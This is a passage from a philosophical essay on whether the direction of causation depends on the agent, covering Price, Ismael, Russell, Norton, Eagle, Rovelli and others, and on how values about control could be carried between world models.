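Price, in *The practical arrow*, uses a doughnut example to explain how agents' deliberation gives causation a direction. Suppose that people who grow up in Berlin tend to crave a certain doughnut later in life. The correlation by itself has no direction, so Price imagines an agent controlling the childhood, and then an agent controlling the craving. Someone who decides to raise a child in Berlin can expect the craving to follow. Someone who induces the craving in an adult can't expect that adult to have grown up in Berlin, because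 the craving now has another source. So the childhood causes the craving, not the reverse. In both cases the agent deliberates and acts before the event she controls, and her control breaks the event's usual link to its past but not its link to its future. Price thinks the link to the past is the one that breaks only because agents like us deliberate before the events we control.

An observer is in a different position. A man watching the woman he loves in a bakery could sensibly hope that she picks that doughnut, because it would be a sign that she is from Berlin. She can't sensibly pick it in order to have grown up there, even if she has forgotten where she grew up. Ramsey had already made the general point that my present choice is irrelevant, for me, to anything in the past, although it can be a sign of the past to someone else.

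### Changing the standpoint

The most drastic change is to reverse what the agent can know. Price imagines creatures in a region of the universe where the physical processes that give time its apparent direction run the other way. They would remember what we call the future and deliberate about what we call the past. Their template would have the same form as ours but with past and future swapped, so they would say that events we call later cause events we call earlier. Price thinks such regions may exist, and that the creatures' view would be as valid as ours. If so, he argues, the direction of causation is perspectival for us whether or not the creatures exist.

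Price also has a version that needs no distant region. An agent could act on a virtual environment whose processes run opposite to its own, like a film playing backwards that the viewer can interfere with. On his account, the direction of causation for that agent follows its own deliberation, not the environment's processes.

Whether something is a fixture or an option can also change in much more ordinary ways. A patient dies for lack of antibiotics. The patient would have lived if a stranger from a distant city had turned up with some, but nobody says the stranger caused the death by staying at home. Woodward explains this by saying that the visit was not a "serious possibility", and he concedes that what people count as serious depends partly on their interests and beliefs. In Price's terms, speakers normally treat what distant strangers do as a fixture, but a speaker in another context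 might treat it as an option. Price considers this an everyday example of what time reversal shows dramatically.

But the two cases differ in a way that matters for value translation. People who don't blame the stranger still accept that a visit would have saved the patient. Treating the visit as an option adds an intervention to consider but doesn't change what would follow from the others. In this respect the case resembles Collingwood's skidding car, in which people who agreed about the causes singled out different ones. Reversed agents, by contrast, disagree with us about what the interventions would do.

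A third change removes the agent's options altogether, leaving something like Dummett's intelligent trees, which only observe. Dummett's view of the trees was more complex than Menzies and Price's. As Price recounts, in *Bringing about the Past* (1964) Dummett agreed that our concept of cause is bound up with intentional action, but he thought the trees could have a thinner concept, tied to explanation, that would also have a direction.

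Dummett imagined the trees watching a world that runs backwards. A sapling shrinks to a pip, and an apple forms around the pip out of the soil. The apple starts to roll, bounces a few times, then leaps into the air and attaches itself to a branch. Nothing about the apple's surroundings when it starts to roll explains why it starts then or goes in that direction. The trees would explain the process much better by starting from a later moment and tracing it back.

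If Dummett is right, careful observers could find a direction in the environment without acting on it. Two translators with opposite time senses could then at least agree on which way explanations run, which weakens the case that the direction of causal structure depends on the agent. But an agent interfering with the backwards film would find that its influence runs in the opposite direction to the explanations. A translator who tied the tenant's control of her heating to the direction of explanation would then mistranslate what she values, because people who value control care about influence.

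Price also shows that having effects is not enough to be an agent. He borrows the angels from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire* and puts one on each Berliner's shoulder, where it tries to predict that person's behaviour. The angels' presence disturbs some Berliners in ways the angels can't foresee, so some predictions are self-defeating. An angel affects the world and has to account for its own presence, but it has no preferences about the world and makes no decisions, so it has no options. Price suggests that a mind could stand in the same relation to its own body. Such a mind would have an empty action repertoire even though its body moved.

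### Foreigners

Price compares "cause" to "foreigner". People on both sides of a border mean the same thing by "foreigner", but each side applies the word to the other, and it would be hard to argue that either is wrong. Foreigners are still real. They exist when nobody is looking, people can be mistaken about who is one, and a census can count them. People learn from travel that who counts as a foreigner depends on who is speaking, and Price thinks we can learn the same about causes.

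Price also uses the word "foreigner" to distinguish two kinds of difference. People on opposite sides of a border can both use the word, but they apply it to opposite groups, which Price calls an intramodal difference. If our distant descendants had no tribes or nations, they would have no position from which to call anyone a foreigner, which he calls an extramodal difference. Reversed agents differ from us intramodally over causes, while creatures that aren't agents differ from us extramodally.

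These differences affect the translation of a value in different ways. If someone values the company of foreigners, a translator on the other side of the border needs to know only which side the value came from. If the value is that tenants control their heating, and we try to translate it for a tree, there is no second standpoint to convert it to. The tree could store a list of which histories were good, but unless it can see the wiring, it will put the flat with the working dial and the flat with the dummy dial in the same predictive state.

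### Ismael's reply

Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, accepts for the sake of argument that reversed creatures are physically possible. She uses "Causal Role" for the job that causal beliefs do when people decide how to act, and agrees that a different relation would play this role for the creatures. Roughly, where we say that A causes B, they would say that B causes A. But she denies that this alone makes "cause" like "foreigner", because that also depends on what "cause" means. It might mean whatever relation plays the Causal Role for the speaker, in which case we and the creatures are both right. Or it might mean the particular relation that plays the role for *us*, in which case the creatures are using our word for something else.

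Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about water illustrates the second reading. He imagined a place where a liquid with a different chemical composition, XYZ, looks and tastes like water, plays the same part in people's lives and is called "water". Almost everyone who considered the case concluded that XYZ isn't water, rather than that "water" refers to different liquids in different places, the way "nearby shops" refers to different shops. Ismael thinks that the relation reversed creatures call "causation" could be like XYZ, and so not be causation. Price says that B is an effect of A if doing A is a means of bringing about B "from an agent's perspective". This doesn't rule out Ismael's suggestion, because "an agent" could mean either whoever is judging or an agent of our kind.

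Ismael distinguishes three ways in which a concept can depend on its users. In pragmatic dependence, a claim is made true by a pattern in the physical facts that can be described without mentioning agents. Many other patterns are equally real, and facts about us explain only why this one is useful to us. With a hidden parameter, a claim's truth depends on something that the context supplies but the sentence doesn't mention, as the truth of "it's raining" depends on a place. With an indexical, the sentence contains a word, such as "I" or "here", that shows that its reference comes from the context.

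She argues that Price's cases establish only pragmatic dependence. To use "nearby" properly, one has to know that what is nearby changes as one moves. Anyone who can use "foreigner" understands that Americans are foreigners in China. But people can use "cause" well without any idea that the direction of causation depends on something about them. A headline announcing the discovery of creatures for whom effects precede causes would baffle them. They have never needed to know about this dependence, since everyone they have talked to has the same time sense.

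Ismael tried Price's example on her classes and on friends who weren't philosophers. Most had no strong intuitions, and those who did were divided. Many agreed that if we had to communicate with reversed creatures, we would start to specify a time direction when we talked about causes. She takes this to show that the concept could acquire a parameter, not that it already has one.

The poll was informal and she gives no numbers. It also counts against the comparison with water, since nearly everyone agrees about XYZ. If speakers are divided or have no opinion about reversed causes, their usage establishes neither that "cause" has a hidden parameter nor that it refers to our relation. Ismael herself says that intuitions about such cases have no basis in linguistic practice. Her better argument is about subject matter. If our own situation were part of what makes causal claims true, someone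 investigating the causes of a disease would be partly investigating herself.

Ismael prefers to compare causation to simultaneity. According to relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference, which is given by a state of motion. Physicists discovered this about the world, not about the word "simultaneous". An account of this kind has to say what stays the same in every frame and what the frame adds. Ismael finds no clear agreement in the literature about what stays the same in the causal case, and she turns to Pearl. In a causal model, the values of exogenous variables are set from outside, and the model determines the values of endogenous variables. Pearl wrote that the choice of which variables are exogenous and which are endogenous creates the direction from cause to effect. Without this choice, the variables still depend on each other,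 but the dependence has no direction.

An agent can't choose arbitrarily which variables to treat as exogenous. Someone who treats the barometer needle as exogenous and air pressure as endogenous will be wrong about what happens when they push the needle. On Ismael's view, the choice reflects the practical position that all of us share. She therefore agrees with Price that the direction of causation is not part of the world as it is independently of any viewpoint, and that this is surprising. But she disagrees that causal claims are therefore partly about us. DeWitt (2026), in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, goes further in defence of Woodward. He argues that Price's case rests on an unacceptable premise. He also argues that we can identify causes through human concerns while treating the causal relation itself as independent of anyone's perspective, and that Ismael's view is consistent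 with this.

### A value passed between agents with opposite time senses

The choice between pragmatic dependence and a hidden parameter makes a practical difference to anyone who has to translate a value. Imagine a lamp with a button. Pressing the button changes the lamp from on to off or from off to on, and otherwise the lamp stays as it is. Let $b$ be the state of the lamp at eleven o'clock (1 for on, 0 for off), $a$ whether anyone presses the button at noon, and $c$ the state of the lamp at one o'clock. Then

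$$c = b + a \pmod 2, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad b = c + a \pmod 2.$$

Any two of the values determine the third, and the rule is the same in both directions of time.

Nina has our time sense. She can see the lamp at eleven, so for her $b$ is a fixture, $a$ is her direct option and $c$ is her indirect option. Otto has the opposite time sense. He remembers one o'clock when he reaches noon, so for him $c$ is a fixture and $b$ is his indirect option. In Pearl's terms, both treat the button as exogenous, but they disagree about which state of the lamp is endogenous.

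Nina values lighting lamps. Her utility function assigns 1 to a history if "my press brought it about that the lamp was on" is true of it, and 0 otherwise. Otto adopts this value in the same words, with "my" referring to whoever presses the button.

| Lamp at eleven | Button at noon | Lamp at one | Nina's value | Otto's value, same words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | not pressed | off | 0 | 0 |
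| off | pressed | on | 1 | 0 |
| on | not pressed | on | 0 | 0 |
| on | pressed | off | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, Otto finds the lamp off at one and presses the button at noon, and the result, as he sees it, is that the lamp is on at eleven. By Nina's standards, he has turned the lamp off. They agree about every event and about the rule, but the translation swaps the values of the two histories in which someone presses the button.

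If "brought it about" has a hidden parameter, Nina's sentence defines a function of both a history and a time sense. It doesn't define a utility function on histories alone until someone specifies the time sense. The word "my" also needs a referent, but that is obvious. The time sense is easier to miss because nothing in the sentence marks it, so Otto could supply his own without noticing.

If the dependence is only pragmatic, the sentence is complete. "Brought it about" refers to the relation Nina's word picks out, and Otto can describe that relation without sharing her standpoint: the lamp was off at eleven, someone pressed the button, and the lamp was on at one. Her sense of time explains why she cares about this pattern rather than its time reverse. Otto should assign 1 to the second row. If he finds the lamp on at one, he should press the button, even though he will think he is turning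 the lamp off.

The value has survived the translation if Nina cares about which histories occur. But if she cares about agents making a difference to whatever is still open to them, Otto's press in the second row isn't what she had in mind, because he found the lamp on and left it off. The translation that uses the same words is then better, and the parameter belongs to the value itself, whatever is true of the word "cause". Ismael's argument about ordinary meaning doesn't settle which of these Nina cares about, and she may not know either, since she has never had to choose between them.

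However, Otto only needs to know which way Nina remembers, and he can learn this by observing her. A translation can therefore be the same whoever makes it, provided that it records the old agent's time sense and the old values make clear whether to apply that time sense or the new agent's. The same condition applied to fixing "control" by the old agent's standards.

Causation is a fairly easy case for translation. Ismael orders concepts by how much of them remains once we remove the human viewpoint. Much remains of spatial relations, and little of the worth of a dollar, cruelty or romantic love, which make sense only within human practices. She puts causation in between. A translator who can state the lamp's rule without a causal direction can then add a direction to it, but may find nothing comparable to start from in the case of cruelty.

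### Agents who share our direction of time

Nina and Otto are unlikely to meet, since all the agents we know of remember the past and act on the future. For these agents, the two readings of "cause" never give different answers. In *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021) argue that there is a physical reason for this. They describe a minimal non-human agent made of sensors, actuators and a learning machine, and claim that the direction in which it deliberates has to match the direction of the irreversible physical processes in those parts. Agents built under the same constraints will therefore agree about what causes what, and Evans and colleagues think this agreement gives causal claims a kind of objectivity.

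Price's best answer is that time reversal was only one way to change the template. The template depends on what an agent can know before it acts and what it regards as under its control, and both can vary between neighbours. He concludes that when agents in other situations disagree with us about which things can be manipulated by manipulating others, there is no objective sense in which we are right and they are wrong.

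The tenant with the dummy dial might support this conclusion, though the stranger with the antibiotics doesn't. Suppose that when the landlord wrote the heating schedule yesterday, he predicted even her experiments, so whenever she turns the dial to 16 to see what happens, the schedule already has the temperature set to 16. The correlation between dial and temperature then holds even when she chooses the setting freely, so by the agency theory's test the dial is, for her, an effective means of changing the temperature. The landlord, who has the schedule, knows that the temperature was settled before she touched the dial. They therefore disagree about whether she controls her heating, even though they share a direction of time.

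The template supports the landlord, but only because Price counts as fixtures whatever an agent could find out *in principle*. The tenant could in principle read the schedule before choosing, so the schedule is a fixture, and so is the temperature that follows from it. If she did read it, she could set the dial to something else, and the correlation would break. If each agent counted only what it can actually find out, she and the landlord would have different fixtures, and neither would be making a mistake given the information available. Price says that the template idealises both knowledge and control. The more it idealises, the less room there is for agents with the same time sense to disagree about causal direction, and the closer the template comes to Woodward's view that there is a fact about it for them to discover.

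Dummett noticed that, even under a generous idealisation, an agent could affect the past without contradiction if nobody could find out about the effect before the agent chose. In *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism*, Norsen and Price (2021) discuss whether quantum particles might have properties that depend in this way on later measurements. If they do, even we have some options about the past. This doesn't seem to happen with heating or barometers, where someone can always check before the agent chooses.

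In another of Price's examples, agents start with the same time sense but end up with opposite ones. Two wormholes lead to a distant region, where clocks sent through one run in the opposite direction to clocks sent through the other, and there is no fact about which are right. What we could manipulate in that region would depend on which wormhole we used. Price concludes that any extension of causal claims to places where we can't act is provisional. But two expeditions that arrived by different wormholes could translate each other's values, as long as each recorded which wormhole it used.

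So agents who share our time sense have little reason to worry about the direction of causation in ordinary matters, but they have more reason to worry about grain, or how finely each agent divides the states of the world. Evans and colleagues point out that an agent's standpoint also depends on its physical capabilities, which affect the variables it uses and where it separates a system from its surroundings. Someone who can only turn a heating dial and someone who can move individual air molecules may remember the same past and still divide the states of the room very differently. Otto could correct for Nina's time sense by learning one fact about her, but to recover her division of states he would need to know everything she can do.

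## Arguments from physics: laws that do not mark causes

The rule for Nina and Otto's lamp is the same in both directions of time and does not show which state of the lamp is the effect. In *On the Notion of Cause*, Russell (1913) argued that all the laws of physics are like this. He wanted philosophers to give up the word "cause", which he said gravitational astronomy never used. He thought the "law of causality" survived, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly supposed that it did no harm.

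An agent could adopt a world model that contains only the laws of physics, and such a model might have no way to represent a tenant's control of her heating. This threat to value translation doesn't depend on what people mean by "cause".

### Russell's arguments

Russell attacked the law that for every event there is another event and a time interval $\tau$ such that, whenever the first event occurs, the second follows after $\tau$. He first explained why there must be an interval. There are always more instants between any two, so no instant is next to another, and a cause that touches its effect must last for a while. If the cause changes during that time, only its later part touches the effect. The earlier part could have been different without changing the effect, so it doesn't belong to the cause. The same reasoning applies to whatever remains, however short. If the cause doesn't change,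 it lasts for some time and then suddenly produces its effect, although it might just as well have done so earlier or not at all, which Russell found too strange to accept.

If time passes between a cause and its effect, something can interfere. In Russell's example, he puts a penny into a ticket machine, but an earthquake wrecks the machine before he can take the ticket, so the penny alone doesn't guarantee the ticket. We could add the absence of an earthquake to the cause, and then the absence of anything else that might interfere, until the cause includes the whole environment. But a law of the form "same cause, same effect" is useful only if the cause can happen again, and the more of the environment we include, the less likely that becomes.

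Russell accepted that there are rough regularities and that they are useful in the early stages of a science. The observation that unsupported bodies usually fall was a step towards the law of gravitation. But physicists wanted to know how fast bodies fall, and that depends on their shape, the density of the air, the latitude, the altitude and, in theory, the positions of the sun and moon.

Physicists ended up with a set of differential equations. For bodies that attract each other by gravity, the positions and velocities at one instant fix the positions at every other instant, earlier or later. The future therefore determines the past in the same sense as the past determines the future. Russell argued that cause and effect still seem asymmetric to many people because they describe the effect vaguely and the cause precisely. A death could have had many causes, while a dose of arsenic seems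 to have only one result. But if the effect is the whole state of the world five minutes later, a dose of arsenic could have many different effects.

Russell also explained why people still believe in causes: they model causes on their own will, which succeeds when what they want happens. Agency theorists later gave a similar account of the concept's origin, but Russell took his as a reason to abandon the concept.

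The earthquake example counts against the idea that causes guarantee their effects, but interventional structure doesn't require them to. "If the tenant turned the dial to 16, the room would cool" can be true even though a burst pipe could have prevented it. The argument from the equations is more serious because it concerns direction.

Eagle (2007) argues in *Pragmatic Causation* that even this argument is weaker than it seems, because it concerns states of the whole system. Relations between local events can be asymmetric even when the laws are not. Perhaps a broken egg soon follows in every history where someone drops an egg onto a stone floor, but many histories contain a broken egg that nobody dropped. If so, the drop determines the breakage, but not vice versa.

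This asymmetry depends on describing the events coarsely, as Russell's arsenic example shows. It also brings back the problem of the earthquake. In Eagle's example, Slim shoots Bruce, but the shot doesn't determine the death, since Sharon might have thrown herself in front of the bullet. A state that does determine the death has to include what was happening everywhere that interference could have come from. In the physics, the gunshot and the empty air that didn't stop the bullet then have the same status, as parts of that state.

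### Norton's dilemma and the dome

Russell's argument from the equations assumes that the laws are deterministic, and in standard quantum mechanics they are not. Norton's argument in *Causation as Folk Science* doesn't depend on determinism. He argues against the view that cause and effect govern nature and that each science should find the causes in its own field. This view either restricts what a science can contain or it doesn't.

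If causation restricts what the sciences can claim, someone should be able to state a restriction that all the sciences obey, and Norton thinks every attempt has failed. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another through empty space, but by the nineteenth century physicists had grudgingly accepted that gravity did so. Others reduced causation to determinism, but quantum mechanics then gave only a probability of 1/2 that a particular radium-221 atom will decay in the next thirty seconds. Philosophers weakened the requirement again, so that causes only had to raise the probabilities of their effects.

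If the view restricts nothing, calling a science causal adds nothing to it. Norton contrasts causation with energy, which also appears in many sciences under different names. Scientists can measure every form of energy in joules, and many processes convert one form into another, so there is good reason to think it is the same thing throughout.

Norton also shows that even Newtonian mechanics, the usual model of a well-behaved causal theory, allows events without causes. Imagine a dome whose surface, at a distance $r$ from the top measured along the surface, lies $h = \frac{2}{3g}r^{3/2}$ below the top, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A point with a mass of one unit slides on it without friction. The force along the surface is $\sqrt{r}$, so Newton's second law gives

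$$\frac{d^2r}{dt^2} = \sqrt{r}.$$

If the mass starts at rest at the top, it can stay there forever, with $r = 0$. But for any time $T$ there is also the solution

$$r(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le T \\ \frac{1}{144}(t-T)^4 & t \ge T. \end{cases}$$

Differentiating this twice gives $\frac{1}{12}(t-T)^2$, which is $\sqrt{r}$, so the motion obeys Newton's law at every moment. The mass can stay at rest for any length of time and then slide off in any direction, although nothing around it has changed. There is also no first moment of motion at which to look for a cause, because $T$ is the last moment at which the mass is at rest.

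Running time backwards makes this less surprising. If we push the mass up from the rim at just the right speed, it comes to a stop exactly at the top. Newton's laws allow the reverse of any motion they allow, so they also allow a mass at rest at the top to start sliding down spontaneously. On a hemispherical dome, the climb would take forever, so reversing it does not give a mass that starts from rest at the top.

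Newton's laws also don't assign probabilities to when the mass starts moving. If it were equally likely to start in each of the infinitely many seconds to come, the probability for each second would be zero, and the probabilities would add up to zero instead of one. We could give the mass a decay rate, like that of a radium atom, but nothing about the dome or Newton's laws determines the rate.

No real dome has this exact shape, since real surfaces consist of atoms. The ideal dome refutes the principle that every event has a cause, but it leaves most of the interventional structure in place. If someone puts the mass down a centimetre from the top, it will slide away from the top, and the equation determines when it will reach each point. Putting the mass exactly at the top is the only intervention with no definite result. The definition of interventional states compares probabilities, so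 it can't classify that case, but this is no reason to doubt the definition elsewhere.

### Causes as folk science

Norton thinks causes have a derivative reality rather than being fictions, and he compares them to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century scientists took heat to be. There is no such fluid, because engines can turn heat into work, which changes the total amount of heat. But when heat flows along a metal bar and none of it becomes work, the total stays the same, and the heat behaves just as the fluid would. Modern physics explains why the old theory works in these cases. Norton thinks physics also explains why, in suitable circumstances, the world behaves as if there were causes and effects.

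People identify these causes by analogy with human action. Acid makes holes in metal foil much as a person pushes over a pile of stones, so we call the acid the cause. Norton doesn't think this analogy is part of what causation is, but he does think that causation, unlike caloric, has no single precise theory. Some people require a cause to be next to its effect, or look for a first cause in every process, and others don't. He compares this to seeing pictures in clouds. People see different pictures, but once someone points one out, others can usually see it too, and the nose in the picture corresponds to a real bulge in the cloud.

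Caloric is an encouraging precedent for translating values between world models. A value about the flow of caloric along a bar would translate easily into modern physics, although a value about the total amount of caloric in a steam engine would not. A designer could likewise translate values about heating controls and fire alarms, as long as the new model includes the conditions under which these devices behave causally.

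The clouds are more worrying because they suggest that two designers could find different causal structures in the same physics. But Norton's examples mostly concern what people are willing to call a cause. For example, two people who disagree about whether gravity acts at a distance can still agree about where the moon would go if the earth vanished.

### Effective strategies

Nancy Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) is the best-known reply to Russell. Her opening example is a life insurance company whose policyholders live longer, on average, than people insured elsewhere, though buying one of its policies is not a way to live longer. Cartwright argued that explaining the difference between effective and ineffective strategies requires causal laws as well as laws of association, which describe only which things occur together.

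Russell seems to be right that causes have little or no place in fundamental physics, and Cartwright seems to be right that we can't choose sensibly without them. Hartry Field (2003), in *Causation in a Physical World*, thought that reconciling these claims was probably the central problem in the metaphysics of causation.

Eagle thinks Russell's argument can be turned against Cartwright's. If a cause must determine its effect, the only real causes of a long life are enormous states that include the insurance policy, the policyholder's diet and everything that might have interfered. Physics then gives no reason to try to change one part of such a state rather than another.

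This goes too far. A physicist who knew the complete state of the world today and had unlimited computing power could change that state so that a particular person holds the policy, calculate what the laws imply for the following decades, and find that the change does not lengthen the person's life. She could then do the same for the person's diet and get a different answer. The laws are therefore enough to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones, provided that someone decides which part of the state to change, keeps the rest as it was, and calculates forwards. The laws don't require any of these choices. She could just as well calculate backwards from the changed state and find that the policy made a difference to the previous decades. The problem that Field describes is therefore to explain where these choices come from.

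### Real but not fundamental

Some philosophers accept Russell's view of fundamental physics without giving up causes. Eagle's own account starts with the logic of "if". If a cause guaranteed its effect, adding conditions couldn't change the result, but adding a condition to a counterfactual can. It can be true both that Bruce would not have died if Slim hadn't fired, and that Bruce would have died if Slim hadn't fired and Sharon had. So "Bruce died because Slim fired" doesn't have to include everything that Sharon might have done. This answers the ticket machine problem, because if Russell hadn't put in the penny, he wouldn't have got a ticket, whatever an earthquake might have done.

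Eagle treats causation as a relation between variables, such as whether Bruce died or whether a field had irrigation, and defines it by how one variable would change if another did. Which variables to use depends on context, but once we choose them, he says, the counterfactuals are objectively true or false. The variables must be coarse, because if every different state of the whole world counts as a different event, we are left with Russell's equations and no distinct causes. Eagle suggests that this coarseness might correspond to our "epistemic and practical limitations". He also cites Judea Pearl, who wrote that causality disappears if the model includes the entire universe, because nothing is left outside to intervene.

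On Eagle's view, physics doesn't show that the existence or direction of causation depends on the agent, but it does raise a problem about the level of detail at which agents describe the world. Agents with different limitations may use different variables and find different dependences, all of them objective. A designer can translate values from one set of variables to another, but has to know which set the old agent used.

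Eagle considers a further objection to his own view, that causes may be dispensable even if they are compatible with physics, because fundamental physics already accounts for every physical event and a complete account is better than an approximate one. He replies that describing how something came about is different from explaining why it did, and that creatures like us need causal explanations. He even suggests that causal talk is legitimate without representing anything beyond what physics describes. His view that physics still settles whether the counterfactuals are true matters more for translation. Whatever "control" represents, we can still use the new model to work out whether the room would have cooled.

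Christopher Hitchcock also regards causation as real but not fundamental, and Eagle agrees with his suggestion that there are many kinds of causal connection. Some variables promote an effect, some inhibit it, and others do either depending on the circumstances. If so, a designer should translate each of the connections that the old values concern, rather than look for a single relation called "cause" in the new model.

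Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, checked Russell's claim that advanced sciences don't mention causes. The word "cause" appeared in 8,288 documents in the online archive of the journal *Science* between October 1995 and June 2003, about 90 a month, while "soil" appeared in 1,007. They agree that Russell's view is plausible for fundamental physics, but think that other sciences do find causes, each with its own kinds of mechanism. They recognise that word counts can't show that these sciences find causes, since scientists might use the word loosely.

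Their main argument concerns what it takes to exist. They follow Daniel Dennett, who proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a complete list of the details. Their version requires that the pattern support predictions from at least one physically possible perspective, and that something about the events can't be tracked from that perspective without it. Napoleon and economic trends are both patterns of this kind. Physics explains how such patterns are possible, and no other science may contradict physics, but physicists need not have terms for these patterns.

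A pattern that no actual agent has noticed is still real if some physically possible agent could use it to make predictions. This criterion rules out the idea that agents create causal structure by acting, and makes that structure observer-independent in one sense. The set of real patterns is the same for everyone, but it contains far more than any one agent could use, and the criterion gives no way to choose between them.

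### Direction from a low-entropy past

None of these positions explains why causes come before their effects. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, considers two balls that collide without losing energy. The second ball has one velocity before the collision and another after it. The collision changes the later velocity if we hold the past fixed, and the earlier velocity if we hold the future fixed. The laws treat both descriptions the same way, and we prefer the first because, as on Price's account, the past is a fixture for us.

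Rovelli thinks it would be a mistake to stop there, because this leaves open why we influence only the future. The only known physical law that distinguishes past from future is the second law of thermodynamics, according to which entropy increases. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a coarse description of a system. It increases because the universe started in a very unusual state of low entropy, an assumption called the past hypothesis. David Albert proposed in 2000 that the asymmetry of causation comes from this source, and Barry Loewer has developed a view similar to Rovelli's.

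Rovelli illustrates the connection with a hot object that occasionally touches one of $N$ cooler objects, chosen at random. Before the contact, the cool objects all have the same energy. Afterwards one of them has a little more, so there are $N$ possible futures that share a single past. Learning which one occurred gives $\log_2 N$ bits of information, and Rovelli argues that the increase in entropy has to pay for it:

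$$\log_2 N < \Delta S \sim C\,\frac{\mathcal{T}}{\tau_a}\,\frac{\Delta T}{T_w}.$$

Here $C$ is the heat capacity of the hot object, $\mathcal{T}$ is the average time between contacts, $\tau_a$ is how long the hot object takes to cool, $\Delta T$ is the difference in temperature, and $T_w$ is the temperature of the cool objects. If the temperatures are equal, the right-hand side is zero and there can be no choice between alternatives.

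The hot object, like the angels in Price's example, has no options. But in the model, laws that are the same in both directions of time can give one past and many futures when entropy is increasing. Two microscopic states may have the same coarse description and still develop into visibly different states. The same could be true of a tenant deciding where to set her dial, if a tiny difference in her brain leads to a different decision.

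This explanation of causal direction doesn't depend on who is judging, because the low-entropy past is a fact about the universe and is the same for every agent in our part of it. If entropy increases the other way in some regions, and Price's time-reversed agents live there, a designer can find out which way it increases in those regions.

A weak point in this argument is that entropy depends on a coarse description, and Rovelli defines the coarse variables partly by what we have access to. Someone who could follow every particle would see no increase in entropy. Rovelli takes the low-entropy past as given in this paper, but refers to a separate discussion of whether it might be perspectival. If it were, the direction of causation would depend on the choice of coarse variables, and a translation that chose them differently could reverse cause and effect. Nothing suggests that this happens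 with the variables people actually use, such as temperature, pressure and density, which all give the same direction.

### An agent that keeps records

Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe a physical system that, unlike Rovelli's hot object, can learn, and they locate causal relations inside it. They agree with Russell that causal concepts don't apply to closed systems, which exchange nothing with their surroundings. But nothing can block gravity, so the universe may be the only closed system, and everything we deal with is open.

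A causal agent, in their sense, is an open system that occupies a limited region and uses a supply of low-entropy energy to stay out of equilibrium. Like the agent that Evans and colleagues describe, it has sensors, actuators and a learning machine. A finite memory records what the sensors and actuators have done, and the learning machine learns how the two sets of records are related. A sensor starts in a low-energy state and the world does work on it, while an actuator starts in a high-energy state and does work on the world. Reversing time would turn each into the other.

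Their example is a source that fires particles at a small hill. Each particle has one of two energies, which are equally likely at first. A low-energy particle rolls back to the source, and a high-energy particle goes over the hill into an absorber. From outside, knowing only averages, we see a source heating an absorber. When a power supply drives the source to emit mostly low-energy particles, the source's entropy falls and the absorber heats up more slowly. This description uses only thermodynamics, without reference to causes.

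Suppose the source is a causal agent. Its memory records a 1 for every low-energy particle it emits and a 0 for every high-energy one. A second record has a 1 for each particle that returns. The learning component gets a reward for each returning particle, learns that low-energy particles return, and makes the source emit almost only those. Since the records are random, two identical agents in identical surroundings will almost certainly have different ones. Milburn and Shrapnel claim that causal relations are relations between these internal records, and that this makes them perspectival.

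The model gives a good physical account of how an agent represents causes, but it doesn't rule out causal relations outside the agent. Two sources with different records will both learn that low-energy particles come back, because they face the same hill. The outside description leaves this out only because it averages over the particles. A physicist who followed one particle could calculate that it would have crossed the hill if it had had more energy, whether or not the source kept records.

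The model does support the threat from grain. Suppose a source could emit only particles with too little energy to cross the hill. Every particle would come back, and the source's records couldn't be used to tell the hill from an infinitely high wall. They would contain less of the interventional structure than those of a source with both energies, although the hill would be the same.

In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Naftali Weinberger, Porter Williams and James Woodward ask which features of the world make causal reasoning work. This fits Woodward's earlier objection that our abilities don't create means-end connections. Russell had already described one such feature, the existence of "relatively isolated" systems, which behave in nearly the same way whatever happens in the rest of the universe. The earth is relatively isolated with respect to falling bodies but not tides.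 If gravity grew stronger with distance, he wrote, the motions of the planets might be just as lawful, but the most distant stars would affect them most and we could never discover the laws. Russell regarded a case in which A causes B as the simplest kind of isolated system, and thought we were lucky to find one.

Milburn and Shrapnel rely on the same luck when they say that we can ignore the sun's gravity when two objects collide in a laboratory, because it is much weaker than the electrical forces between them. The relative strengths of forces don't depend on any agent's records. They explain why agents can change one thing while leaving most others alone, and why different agents who do so tend to get the same results.

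### What a translation needs besides the laws

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, propose keeping physical and causal descriptions separate. The physical equation $f = ma$ has no causal direction. A causal model contains $a := f/m$, where $:=$ means that changing the force changes the acceleration, but not the reverse. We can turn a causal model into a physical one by replacing every $:=$ with an equals sign, but they say there is currently no established method for going the other way. They mainly want to know whether minds can cause physical events, and they argue that physics can't rule this out because it has no concept of cause.

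A designer who translates values through the equations therefore loses the direction of causation. "The dial sets the heating" and "the heating sets the dial" become the same equation, so the designer has to get the direction from somewhere else. One source is experiment, as when Ortega's visitor moved the mercury column by hand. The other is the boundary conditions, meaning the particular state in which the universe started.

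A complete physical description includes the wiring, so it distinguishes the flat with the working dial from the flat with the dummy dial, which predictive states do not. But the laws alone don't justify saying that the tenant with the working dial controls the temperature, rather than that the temperature at eight o'clock controls where the dial was at seven.

The low-entropy past provides one. We can look for histories that obey the laws, start from the same low-entropy state, match the actual history on a coarse description until seven o'clock, and in which the tenant then turns the dial to 16. Such histories should be easy to find if a tiny difference in her brain is enough. In the first flat the room is colder by eight, and in the second it is not. We could also look for histories that match the actual one from eight o'clock onwards but differ earlier. These are much harder to find,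 because the gas meter, the warmth of the walls and the tenant's memory would all have to end up the same.

A target model that contains only the fundamental laws loses the direction of causation, but one that also includes the boundary conditions may keep it. Because the boundary conditions are part of the world, they are the same for every designer. The exception is when an agent and its environment run in opposite directions in time, like the viewer who interferes with Price's backwards film. The designer then has to know how entropy changes in both the agent and the environment.

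The procedure still used a coarse description to state that two histories match until seven o'clock and to locate the dial. Here the old values provide that description, because they concern a dial, a room and a tenant. If the old utility function only assigns value to control, without specifying what counts as a controller or what it might control, the designer has to choose the variables, and the laws and boundary conditions don't determine that choice.

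## Theorems and models in which causal structure depends on the agent's actions

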